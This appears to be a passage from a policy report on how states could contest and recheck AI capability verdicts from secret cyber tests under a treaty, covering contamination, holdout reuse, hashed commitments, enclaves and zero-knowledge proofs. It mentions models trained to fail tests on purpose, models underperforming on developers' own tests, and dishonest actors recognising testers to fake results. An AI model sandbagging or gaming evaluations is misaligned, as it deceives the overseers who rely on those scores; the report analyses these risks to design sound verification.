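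Errors in the answer key could also expose contamination. If a model repeats a wrong reference answer that an ordinary mistake would not produce, it has probably seen the key in training, and its correct answers become suspect too. OpenAI found signs that leading models had seen some SWE-bench Verified problems in training. If the test was secret, though, the state would have to explain how its developer got the answers.

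An evaluator could show the accused state one task instead of all of them. McCaslin and colleagues ask for one example with a sample answer and a statement of how typical it is. In their model text, they black out the dangerous details and note that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty. Reed and colleagues think that one example can give outsiders valuable insight into a private benchmark while preserving many of its benefits. The state would learn what kind of work the test involves, but nothing about faults in the other 39 tasks, and the evaluator is unlikely to pick a faulty task as its example. Showing every task spoils the set for later tests, so the state's request is most reasonable for tasks that the evaluator does not plan to reuse.

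### What the state can find out for itself

Once the accused state, or the company behind the model, knows the test conditions, it can run the model under them on public cyber tasks before asking to see transcripts or the secret tasks. It can then change the token budget, the tools and the number of attempts one at a time and measure how each affects the score. Rewording the instructions is also worth trying, since the Princeton researchers found that agents can fail when someone rephrases a request without changing its meaning. If changing a setting barely moves the score, an objection to that setting is not worth making. The results are only a rough guide, because the public tasks may be easier than the secret ones or may have been in the model's training data.

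Only the developer can search the training data for contamination. It can search for public tasks directly. If the tasks are secret, it does not know what text to search for, but a description of where they came from may be enough to start. For example, if the evaluator adapted them from a particular university's hacking platform, the developer can check how much material from that platform the model trained on.

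The developer of a closed model may already have much of what the evaluator wants to keep secret. If the evaluator reaches the model through the developer's own service, the developer's computers receive every prompt and produce every reply. Unless the developer has agreed to keep no logs, it can read the tasks and reconstruct most of the transcripts. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't get these records when the evaluator runs the model on its own servers, as CAISI did with the Chinese models. Two states could therefore have very different amounts of evidence for contesting the same verdict, and a disclosure rule would have to allow for that.

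A low score from the state's own tests will not persuade many people, because the state controls how hard it tries. Its tests would be more convincing if it used them to make a prediction that the evaluator could check. If the state finds that its model solves far fewer public tasks with 10 million tokens than with 50 million, it can predict a score below 20 on the secret tasks at the smaller budget and ask the evaluator to run that one test. The evaluator would not have to show the state any of the secret tasks, and both sides would learn whether the verdict depended on the token budget.

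## Can the verdict be rechecked without exposing the tests?

The evaluator can run its 40 secret tasks again with a smaller token budget and report only whether the score still reaches 20. The accused state sees none of the tasks, but it learns a little about the test from each recheck it requests. The safety of rechecks depends on how much the state learns in total and what it could do with that information.

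### What each disclosure gives away

Test settings reveal very little. Knowing that the evaluator allowed five attempts and 50 million tokens doesn't help anyone solve a particular task or fail it on purpose. The scaffold's code is an exception if the evaluator wrote it, because it may elicit more capability from the model than the developer's own software does.

The number of different results the state could have received is a rough measure of how much it can learn from the one it gets.

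| What the evaluator releases about 40 tasks | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Whether the score reached the limit | 2 |
| The number of tasks solved | 41 |
| How many tasks had 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 successes | about 1.2 million |
| Pass or fail for each numbered task | about 1.1 trillion |
| Successes out of five for each numbered task | about 10³¹ |

The state can recount the attempts under a different rule using only the six numbers in the middle row, because the formula doesn't depend on which task had which number of successes. The state needs the numbered list only to choose which transcripts to request or to match successes with token use.

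A single numbered list of results contains no task text and is nearly harmless, but several lists together reveal more. If a developer trains a new version of its model on one kind of software flaw, and tasks 4, 17 and 31 change from failed to solved, the developer can guess what those tasks are about. The evaluator can make this much harder by shuffling the task numbers before each release.

Transcripts reveal at least as much as the tasks, because a successful attempt usually shows the instructions, the target and a working solution.

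### What a state could do with the tasks

A developer in an ordinary competition would train on leaked tasks to raise its score. An accused state wants a low score, so it would be more likely to train its model to fail those 40 tasks while keeping its general hacking ability. Accidentally training on the tasks works against the state, because it raises the next model's score and could produce a false verdict.

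Accidental training on test data seems to be common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of the 31 models it examined. It also cites a 2026 study in which leaked tasks inflated scores more when the leak or the model was larger.

Sharing transcripts from a cyber test is also dangerous because successful attempts are worked examples of attacks, which a developer could use to train a more dangerous model. Handing over the evaluator's scaffold would give the state a better attack tool if that scaffold brought out an ability the developer had never managed to elicit. A standard public scaffold, like the one CAISI used for most of its tests of GLM-5.2, carries no such risk.

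A state could also get its model just under the limit without seeing any tasks, if the evaluator agreed to test as many versions as the state submitted. Suppose it submits ten versions that would each solve 55% of all tasks of this kind. Each version has about a 21% chance of solving fewer than 20 of the 40 by luck. If the ten results were independent, at least one version would pass about 91% of the time. Versions of the same model tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the real figure would be lower, but each extra attempt would still improve the state's chance of passing.

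Developers have done the same thing in the other direction. Trask and colleagues cite a case in which a leading developer tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the highest scorer.

### How often can an evaluator reuse a secret test?

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) study this problem in machine learning in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Researchers score the programs they build on data they have set aside, called a holdout. As with an evaluation set, the score stops being a fair estimate once they have used earlier scores to decide what to change.

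One of their results limits the damage by counting possible answers. If a fresh test would mislead with probability β, and the analyst has already seen answers that could have come out in N different ways, the chance of a misleading result is at most

N × β

Suppose a fresh set of tasks would wrongly clear a model over the limit one time in 1,000. After the state has received one yes-or-no answer, that chance is at most two in 1,000. After one score out of 40, it is at most 41 in 1,000. After ten yes-or-no answers, or one numbered list of passes and failures, the bound N × β exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. These bounds assume the state makes the best possible use of every answer, so the real chance would usually be lower.

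Dwork and colleagues also describe a way to answer many more questions safely. A program stands between the analyst and the holdout and, for each question, compares the result on the analyst's own data with the result on the holdout. If the two are close, it confirms only that; otherwise it returns a figure with random noise added. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of disagreements between the two results grows no faster than the square of that size.

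An evaluator could adapt this method by using public cyber tasks in place of the analyst's own data. But the result describes how capacity grows with holdout size, and does not mean that a holdout as small as 40 tasks could safely allow 40², or 1,600, disagreements.

For a treaty, the simplest protection is to give only yes-or-no answers and cap their number. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a test set that reveals only whether a claim passed, never an estimate. This suits a capability verdict well, since the question is whether the score reached the limit.

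### Ways to recheck a verdict

Several methods let an evaluator support its verdict while keeping most of its tasks secret, but each settles only some of the state's possible objections.

| Method | Objections it can help settle | Secret tasks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a fingerprint beforehand | Selection | None |
| Re-running the same tasks with one setting changed | Conditions | None |
| Re-running on reserve tasks | Chance, selection | None if the evaluator runs the model itself |
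| Publishing a random sample of tasks | Wrong tasks, wrong grading, outside help | The sample |
| Sealed hardware | Altered model | None |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Altered model | None |

Neutral experts who read the tasks and transcripts in confidence could examine all of these objections, if both states trusted them.

### Publishing a fingerprint beforehand

Before the first run, the evaluator can put the tasks, the protocol and the decision rule into separate files and publish each file's hash with the date. This takes almost no time or money, and nobody can work out a file from its hash. If the state later challenges the verdict, the evaluator can show the protocol and the decision rule, and anyone can check that they match the published hashes.

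The evaluator should add a long random number to each file before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could guess a short text, such as "breach if 20 of 40", and check the guess against the hash. The evaluator should also publish a separate hash for each part, including each task, so that it can reveal one task later and keep the rest secret.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, suggest a similar use, in which a company could publish the hash of a benchmark that it never releases and show that its successive models improve on it.

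A fingerprint proves that the evaluator did not drop tasks, add tasks or change the pass mark after seeing the results. It would have let readers check CAISI's statement that it committed to its benchmarks before seeing DeepSeek V4 Pro's results. But an evaluator could publish fingerprints for ten plans and open only the plan that gave the result it wanted. The states would therefore need a common register and a rule that the evaluator must open every plan it registered for a given model.

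The method does not show that the evaluator followed its plan, that it avoided tuning the scaffold on the same tasks before registering them, or that the tasks were any good.

### Running the test again

If the dispute is about a setting, the evaluator can run the same 40 tasks again with only that setting changed. A difference between the two scores then can't come from an easier or harder set of tasks. Variation between attempts can still cause a small difference, so the evaluator should run each task several times under each setting.

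If the state claims that the evaluator tuned its scaffold to the tasks, or that the tasks had leaked, running the same tasks again would repeat any such fault. The evaluator then has to use reserve tasks that no one has used for tuning and no model has seen. If tuning or leaks raised the first score, the second should be lower.

The state may want to supply its own prompt and scaffold. The evaluator would then be running a rival government's software alongside its secret tasks, so it should disconnect the machine from the internet and release only the agreed count. The state should also have to fix its settings in advance, or it could keep adjusting them until the score fell.

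A low score under the state's settings helps it only if the agreement makes those settings the ones that count.

The evaluator can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so it can reuse the reserve tasks. If it has to reach a closed model through the developer's service, each re-run exposes the tasks to the developer, and they can't be used again.

Reserve tasks also come from the same authors as the original ones and usually have the same kind of grader. If those authors misunderstood what the threshold means, or if the grader passes wrong answers, a re-run would probably repeat the error, and the second score would seem to confirm the first.

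### Publishing a random sample

Nobody can check the tasks themselves without reading them. The evaluator can choose some at random, show them to the state with their transcripts, and retire them from the test, because future models may train on the tasks once they are public.

A small sample is weak evidence about a large pool. If 26% of the pool were flawed, an evaluator who drew ten tasks at random would still get ten sound ones about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). So if nobody finds a flaw in ten tasks, we still cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, that a quarter of the pool is flawed.

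The invented test is small, so the state learns more from ten tasks. The evaluator can also draw the ten only from the 27 solved tasks, where the state needs to find eight bad ones to overturn the verdict. If eight were bad, a random ten would miss all of them only about 1% of the time, compared with nearly 8% if the sample came from all 40 tasks.

A sample of ten solved tasks without flaws would therefore greatly weaken the claim that the test was faulty. If two of the ten had flaws, the state could expect five or six flawed tasks among the 27. That would not be enough to win, but it would justify asking for more.

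The evaluator must not choose the sample, and it should not be able to predict which tasks will be drawn. The two sides could agree to select tasks using the numbers from a future public lottery, provided the evaluator has already published the hash of each task. Without the hashes, the evaluator could fix a faulty task before showing it.

The evaluator would lose a quarter of its test and have to write ten new tasks. The results of later models would then no longer be strictly comparable with those on the original 40. An evaluator that regularly replaces its tests can avoid some of these problems by publishing each old set after retiring it. Outsiders could then check the general standard of its work, though too late to help a state it had already accused.

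Publishing a sample of the tasks does not resolve an objection to the token budget or the counting rule, because the state could see every task and still disagree about both.

### Sealed hardware

The methods so far assume that one side can see the model. If the model is secret as well as the tests, neither side wants to hand its secret to the other. One solution is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer where the chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it.

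Trask and colleagues describe how an evaluator and a developer can use one:

1. One side rents the machine. It can switch the machine off, but it has no other special powers over it.
2. Each side asks the chip for a signed hash of the software that is running and compares it with the software they agreed on. The signature depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip.
3. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its tasks, both over encrypted connections.
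4. Each side reads the other's code. Either may black out trade secrets, but the hidden parts can then use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. When both sides approve, the machine runs the test and sends the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.

In the first live trial, Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights it keeps secret. AVERI, a nonprofit institute for AI auditing, evaluated the model with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. Singapore's institute ran its own secret prompts on the same model. In an earlier pilot in 2024, Britain's institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined had used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of data, so neither side had risked anything valuable.

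The extra computing needed is small, and Trask and colleagues cite a figure of less than 5%. On newer Nvidia chips, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown of about 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard software. Both work for Confidential.ai, which sells this kind of computing. In the Google trial, legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than the computing.

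These costs have fallen quickly. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) in an enclave. The enclave could use only ordinary processors, not the graphics chips on which large models normally run. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same kind of processor without the enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the graphics chip. The paper's headline figure, 21.7 times, matches the cost of the ordinary processor without the enclave relative to the graphics chip.

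The compressed model also scored 51.4% on a knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version on the graphics chip. The lower score would favor an accused state, but a verdict requires testing the full model.

NIST's *Announcement* (2026) reports that CAISI, the American institute, signed a research agreement in March with OpenMined, whose software Trask and colleagues used. They plan to study how to test AI systems when the data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential, including for national security reasons. The announcement does not mention using Trask and colleagues' method in disputes between states.

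### Can a rival state trust the chip?

An enclave protects both sides only if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't work together against one of them. That was a strong assumption in the Google trial, because Google owned the model and the cloud, and its services signed and checked the report on what software was running. Some of Google's code remained closed to inspection, because rebuilding the model from open components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew about these limits and accepted them.

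China would be unlikely to accept the same conditions in a case brought by the United States. The enclave chips that Trask and colleagues discuss come from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, all American companies. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on several manufacturers' enclaves, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This makes a score harder to fake, but breaking any one of the enclaves would then be enough to leak the model or the tasks.

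The trial also used short prompts and a model small enough for one graphics chip. A cyber test would also need target computers inside the enclave. The largest models need many chips working together, which Trask and colleagues describe as their next step. They speculate that an enclave could automatically stop a test if a model tampered with its own test software, which would help guard against cheating.

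Sealed hardware would show whether the evaluator had tested the right model and reported the score that the agreed software produced. It would also let an evaluator test a closed model without showing the developer the tasks. It can't resolve objections to the settings, the grader or the choice of tasks, because it would run a bad test exactly as agreed.

The state could learn more from an enclave by running its own checking program inside it. The program could read the transcripts and report only a number, such as how many successful attempts searched for the answer online. The evaluator would have to inspect the program first to make sure it couldn't leak the text of a task by encoding it in the number. This would help the state test objections about outside help and grading without anyone on its side reading a transcript.

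### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that somebody carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing the secret inputs. The proof rests on mathematics, so a state would not have to trust a chip manufacturer. In principle, an evaluator could prove that a model, identified by its hash, got a particular score on a set of tasks, also identified by its hash.

South and colleagues built a system of this kind. It converts a model into a long list of arithmetic conditions and produces a proof for each piece of output. It can then combine the proofs into one that shows the overall score without revealing the individual answers. For a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters, each proof took 2,781 seconds to produce and under three seconds to check. A language model needs one proof for every token it writes. South and colleagues concluded that the system was too slow for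 leading models.

Proving a model's output has since become much faster. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking the output of AI services, cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, at a cost of 6.4 cents. This is still 41 to 50 times as long as running the model takes. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a company's claim of 53 tokens per second for a model of similar size, but the claim comes from a blog post that was not peer-reviewed.

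At Solberg's rate, proving an attempt that used 50 million tokens would cost about $780. Under any-of-5 scoring, the evaluator needs to prove only one successful attempt for each of the 27 solved tasks, so the total would be about $21,000. The work would take one chip about a year, or 27 chips about two weeks. The real cost would probably be higher, because the longest text Solberg proved was 16,384 tokens and proving gets more expensive per token as the text gets longer.

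Solberg's proofs are also not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the model, and about 20,000 of them would expose its weights, which is unacceptable for a closed model, though harmless for an open-weight one. The proofs also reveal information about the text being processed, which here would include the secret tasks. Anthropic's FlashProve, a competing system that Solberg describes, hides the weights, but under its default settings each proof checks only one token.

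Another difficulty is that these systems prove calculations with whole numbers, while models normally run on rounded fractions. Solberg's whole-number version of one model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. The two versions would soon write different texts, so a proof about the whole-number version would not verify a recorded run of the original. An evaluator could avoid this by running the test on the whole-number version. That version may be slightly weaker, but a lower score would favour the accused state.

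In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to check the ordinary version of a model by proving a random selection of its calculations. Song designed the method to catch companies that secretly replace an advertised model with a cheaper one. By default it tolerates errors in almost half of the computation, and it is not guaranteed to catch small changes to the output. In a cyber test, an evaluator who inserted a few decisive commands into an attempt might escape detection.

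Even a perfect proof about the model would not show whether a hacking attempt succeeded, because that depends on how the target computer responds. The proof would have to cover that computer too, and South and colleagues point out that proving what happens when a computer runs code written by a model is much harder than proving that the model wrote it. For now, proofs are realistic for short answers from medium-sized open-weight models, and sealed hardware is the better choice for anything larger.

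### Testing the invented model again

Suppose the evaluator in the treaty case wrote 100 tasks, published a hash of each one and used 40. The state claims that the evaluator tuned its scaffold on those 40, so the 27 successes overstate what the model can do. The two sides agree to run the 60 reserve tasks with the same scaffold, budget and any-of-5 scoring.

They also agree on a decision rule. The re-run confirms the verdict if the model solves at least 38 of the 60, the lowest count whose 95% interval lies entirely above 50%. It overturns the verdict if the model solves 22 or fewer, because the interval then lies entirely below 50%.

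The model solves 36, or 60%. The interval runs from about 47% to 71%, so the re-run neither confirms nor overturns the verdict.

Combining the two results would be unfair here, because the state says that tuning inflated the first 27, and the combined score includes them. That score is 63 tasks solved out of 100, with an interval of about 53% to 72%. Using it would be fair if the state had blamed the first result on chance, because running more tasks addresses that objection.

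The two sides could have predicted that the re-run would probably be inconclusive. If a model's true success rate is 60%, it has only about a 35% chance of solving 38 or more of 60 tasks. Statisticians call this chance the power of a test, and they commonly aim for 80%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to use such a calculation, where possible, to decide how many tasks they need. The number of tasks is

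n = ((1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀))²

where p₀ is the limit, p₁ is the model's true success rate, 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence and 0.84 is the value for 80% power. For a limit of 50% and a true rate of 60%, n is about 194.

The table gives rounded results for other success rates. It assumes five attempts per task and uses AISI's average price of about $10 for an attempt limited to 50 million tokens.

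| Model's true success rate | Unseen tasks needed | Attempts | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 780 | 3,900 | $39,000 |
| 60% | 190 | 950 | $9,500 |
| 67.5% (27 out of 40) | 60 | 300 | $3,000 |
| 80% | 20 | 100 | $1,000 |

The reserve of 60 tasks would have been about right if the model's true rate had been its original score of 67.5%. But a score that led to an accusation is more likely to be too high than too low, because unluckily low scores don't lead to accusations. A careful evaluator would plan for a lower rate and keep more tasks in reserve.

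A government could easily pay $9,500 for computing, but it would have much more trouble finding 190 unseen tasks. AISI's full set of short cyber tasks, which it used to compare Chinese and American models, had 96. CAISI's largest cyber benchmark has 285 puzzles, but they are public, so a model may have trained on them. An evaluator with 100 tasks could confirm a verdict against a model that solves 80% of them. For a model that solves 60%, it would need 190 tasks beyond the first 40 and any it had used for tuning, so it would have to more than double its collection.

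More attempts at the 60 reserve tasks would not make up for having so few, but the two sides could accept a weaker standard of proof. The calculation above allows a 2.5% chance of confirming a verdict against a model that is exactly at the limit. If the two sides allowed 5%, the evaluator would need about 150 tasks instead of 190.

They could also agree that an evaluator may accuse a state only when that state's model is well above the limit. Each challenge would then take fewer resources to settle and use up fewer secret tasks, but models slightly over the limit would go unchallenged.

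## Who has to prove what, and could a state contest in bad faith?

The re-run of the invented model was inconclusive, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The verdict falls if the evaluator has to prove a breach, and stands if the accused state has to prove that it complied.

Proposals for verifying AI agreements often put the burden of proof on the state being examined. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls this state the Prover, because it has to show credibly that it is following the agreement, and the state that checks it the Verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, uses the same terms.

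This arrangement suits a limit on AI chips better than a limit on ability. A state can let inspectors count the chips it has declared, but it can hardly prove that its model lacks an ability, because failing a test proves much less than passing one. For a limit on ability, it makes more sense for the evaluator to carry the main burden of proof.

The accused state also has evidence that the evaluator can't get, because it can run its model at will and its developer knows what went into the training data. A fair rule would require each side to prove what it is best placed to know.

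| Question | Who holds the evidence | Who should have to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the evaluator follow the agreed protocol? | Evaluator | Evaluator |
| Was this the state's model? | Both | Evaluator, using a hash or version name that the state has confirmed |
| Had the model met the tasks in training? | The state's developer | State |
| Did outside help or bad grading produce the score? | Evaluator | Evaluator, once the state gives a specific reason for doubt |
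| Would other permitted settings give a lower score? | Both can test it | State makes a prediction and the evaluator checks it |

The evaluator would first show the score and the minimum facts about its method. The state would then have to identify a fault that could change the result, and the evaluator would have to show that the fault did not change it. In the invented case, if the state's complaint about tuning was well founded, the inconclusive re-run would end the dispute in the state's favour. The evaluator could accuse the state again later, using more tasks.

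### Can a secret method support a binding verdict?

The strictest answer is that a verdict should not bind a state that cannot see how the evaluator reached it. None of the main proposals for verifying AI agreements seems to take this position, but the case for it is strong. A state that sees only a score cannot tell an honest finding from a mistake or an invention, and the evaluator may belong to a rival government. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also think the science of evaluations is at such an early stage that many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify effectively, even if evaluators solve the problems of security and of testing the right model.

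In the nearest precedent, the Veerpalu ruling, the ski federation lost because it could not justify its decision limits. However, a state that wanted to wreck a test could use a strict disclosure rule to demand every task. The evaluator would then have to either drop the case or reveal the tasks and make the test unusable.

The opposite answer is that tests must stay secret to work. An evaluator that reveals its tasks to win one case may have none left for testing the next model. Every party to the agreement depends on those tests, including the accused state, which will want the evaluator to use them on its rivals. The accused state can also defend itself without seeing the tasks, since it can study its own model as much as it likes.

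Harack and colleagues lean this way, listing "Transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among their best practices in verification. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) does too. It is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants states to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Under the draft, an international technical body tests models, and governments "may be informed" which tests it runs and may receive a summary of the results. The secrecy does less harm here because the body uses the tests to decide whether the treaty's limits on training and research need to change, not to convict a state.

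The same draft requires the technical body to pass everything it receives or generates to the United States and China. If that includes test tasks, they would not be secret from the two countries where most leading models are built, which are also the most able to train a model on them. Smaller states would have to accept verdicts on trust.

Baker and colleagues would also keep test output to a minimum, ideally a yes or no. They want to protect the tested state's models, data and code, so their proposal offers less support for hiding the evaluator's method.

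A third view is that a verdict should carry more weight the more the evaluator discloses. Baker and colleagues come closest to it in their advice on ambiguous findings. They describe a series of increasingly severe responses, from a request for clarification through a focused investigation and more intrusive checks to a precautionary pause and partial penalties. They do not tie these steps to disclosure, but an agreement could do so:

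| What the evaluator has shown | What the verdict could justify |
|---|---|
| The score alone | A request for clarification |
| The minimum facts about the method | Temporary restrictions, and a re-run if the state asks for one |
| The minimum facts, plus a re-run or a review by neutral experts that supports the verdict | Penalties |

This scale gives the evaluator a reason to disclose more. But a fully documented test can still be a bad one, so penalties should also depend on a check of the result. An unsupported verdict can also do political damage before it has any legal effect, as President Reagan's accusation against the Soviet Union did. Even so, a sliding scale with a minimum for penalties seems the most workable of the three, because it protects the state from being punished on the basis of an unexplained score and lets the evaluator keep its tasks private.

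### How the European Union handles it

The nearest existing procedure applies to companies. It governs the European Commission's evaluations of AI models (Article 92 of the AI Act) and its fines (Article 101). The Commission has adopted detailed rules on hearings and access to the file, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). They entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A case could run as follows:

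1. **Evaluation.** The Commission decides what access it needs, which can include the model's weights and everything the company's own employees can see. It can also make the company switch off its logging, so that the company can't read the test tasks on its own servers. If the Commission appoints outside experts, the company can challenge their independence.
2. **Preliminary findings.** The company has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence.
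3. **Access to the file.** Once it has the preliminary findings, the company can ask for the documents they mention, with confidential parts blacked out. Lawyers, economists and technical experts from outside the company can normally read the whole file without redactions, but may not pass it on to the company.
4. **Decision and review.** The Commission decides on a fine. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

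Access through outside advisers is a compromise between full disclosure and secrecy, and a treaty could copy it. The accused government would have to find experts who do not work for it, and the evaluator would have to trust them not to report back. But companies have no right to see the Commission's internal documents, though the Commission may disclose them if it needs them to prove an infringement. The rules do not mention test tasks or transcripts. If the Commission treated the records of its own evaluation as internal, even the outside experts might not see the most important evidence.

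The Commission first used its powers over these models on 29 August 2026, when it sent companies formal requests for information (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Those requests did not trigger the rights to reply and to see the file, which begin only with preliminary findings. There seems to be no public case of a company using either right. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a further draft from October that would also let platform and model operators see the file only through outside advisers.

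### How a state could abuse the right to contest

A state that knows its model is over the limit could use the procedure to buy time. The Veerpalu case took more than two years from blood sample to ruling, and in that time a developer could release several newer models. The state could also raise one objection after another, each prompting a re-run. If each re-run has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing the model and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one clears it is 27% after three re-runs and 65% after ten.

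The state's own tests are another weak point because a model may score below its real ability on its developer's tests, whether or not anybody intended it to. An evaluator that tests a closed model through the developer's service faces a related risk. Baker and colleagues warn that dishonest actors might recognise a tester from its prompts or internet address and fake the results, although they add that recognising tests may be difficult. Low scores from the state's own tests should therefore be enough to justify a re-run but never to overturn a verdict.

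The evaluator can act in bad faith too. It could accuse a rival repeatedly, knowing that each accusation takes up the rival's time and damages its reputation even if it fails. Scher and colleagues guard against something similar by allowing at most 20 challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites) a year in any one country.

### Making each objection a prediction

A rule could require every objection to name the disputed setting, the setting the state proposes instead and the result it expects. For example, a state could object to a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, propose 10 million and predict a score below 20. A general complaint that the evaluator pushed too hard would not qualify.

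The rule should apply only after the evaluator has handed over the minimum facts, because a state can't name a setting that the evaluator has not disclosed. Faulty tasks and bad grading are not settings, so for those the state could instead name the kind of fault and how many of the 27 successes it expects to be thrown out.

An honest prediction can also fail by chance. A model that would solve 40% of all tasks of this kind has about a 13% chance of solving 20 or more of a fresh set of 40, and about a 0.2% chance of doing so on each of three independent sets. If its true rate is 45%, the chances are about 32% and 3%. One failed prediction is therefore poor evidence of bad faith, but several in a row could justify making the state pay for further re-runs.

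The state should have to file all its objections at once, so that it cannot keep raising new ones. The evaluator could then make every change the agreement allows and run the test once. The combined run would not show which change mattered, but it would give a model over the limit only one chance to pass by luck. The state should be able to add an objection later only if it relies on facts the evaluator disclosed late.

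### Time limits and temporary restrictions

Existing deadlines vary widely. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, which they shortened because digital developments spread quickly. Five days may be enough to answer a question, but it is little time to run a model on public tasks under several settings and prepare a defence. The EU's 21-day deadline seems more realistic, provided it starts when the state receives the minimum facts.

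The evaluator needs a deadline as well. The Commission can normally impose a fine up to five years after the conduct, and each investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years. A state under a similar rule could remain under suspicion long after people had stopped using the model. The American and British institutes published their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model's release, so re-running a small test should take days or weeks. Either side could get more time if it gave good reasons, as companies can under the EU rules.

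Temporary restrictions reduce the benefit of stalling, because they apply while the dispute continues. If the matter is urgent and there is initial evidence of a breach, the Commission can impose them before it opens formal proceedings, and can keep a model off the market. But once a restriction is in place, the evaluator gains from delay, so the restriction should expire automatically if the evaluator misses a deadline.

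The effect of a restriction depends on how the developer releases the model. If the model is unreleased, a short delay prevents its spread and does little lasting harm if the accusation proves wrong. A company can limit access to a closed model at any time, although it loses income. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a restriction would mostly affect hosted services and future versions. Testing open-weight models before release would do far more to prevent stalling than any deadline set afterwards.

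Some measures are too drastic to use while a verdict is in dispute. Baker and colleagues mention switching off some or all of a state's AI computing clusters, but only in extreme cases because of the economic cost. Scher and colleagues would allow states with credible evidence of dangerous development to go as far as sabotage or military strikes, normally as a last resort. Their short deadlines are meant to persuade states to wait for a ruling first. A strike based on a mistaken score could not be undone, so temporary restrictions should include only measures that the evaluator can reverse.

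### When one side refuses a re-run

Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and that an agreement can make refusal a violation in itself. A capability verdict could likewise stand if the accused state refused access to its model, but it should lose its binding force if the evaluator refused a re-run it could carry out.

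Both rules need exceptions. An evaluator could demand access so intrusive that any state would refuse, then claim a breach, so the presumption should apply only to forms of access listed in the agreement. An evaluator that had run out of unseen tasks would have a genuine reason to refuse, and neutral experts could review its transcripts instead.

A state that refuses must also face consequences it can't block. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a challenge inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, which would seem to let either of them veto an inspection of itself. The EU avoids this because companies have no vote. According to Mondaq, a company that obstructs an evaluation can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Appealing without a good case is also risky because the Court can increase the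 fine.

### False accusations and missed breaches

Stricter protection for accused states lets more real breaches go unpunished. Suppose a test flags 80% of models over the limit and 5% of those that comply. Requiring a model to fail a second, independent test with the same error rates before any penalty would cut wrongful penalties from 5% of compliant models to 0.25%, but it would raise the share of breaches that escape a penalty from 20% to 36%.

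How far one accusation can be trusted depends on how common breaches are among the models the evaluator tests.

| Share of tested models over the limit | Accusations that are right after one test | Accusations that are right after two tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 25% | 84% |
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 97% |
| 1 in 2 | 94% | 99.6% |

These figures assume that the two tests make independent errors, which is optimistic if the same people wrote both sets of tasks.

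The states also have to decide how certain they need to be before they act. If F is the harm done by acting against a compliant state and M is the harm done by ignoring a breach, acting is worthwhile when the probability of a breach is above

F / (F + M)

If ignoring a breach would be three times as harmful as wrongly delaying a release for a short time, the delay is justified whenever the probability of a breach is above 25%. If wrongful sanctions would be nine times as harmful as letting a breach go unpunished, the states should require a 90% probability of a breach before imposing them. If one in ten tested models is over the limit, one positive test would justify the delay but not the sanctions, and two positive tests would justify both.

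Scher and colleagues would give much more weight to missed breaches. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, and they set their training limits deliberately low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. If M is that large, the formula justifies acting on weak evidence.

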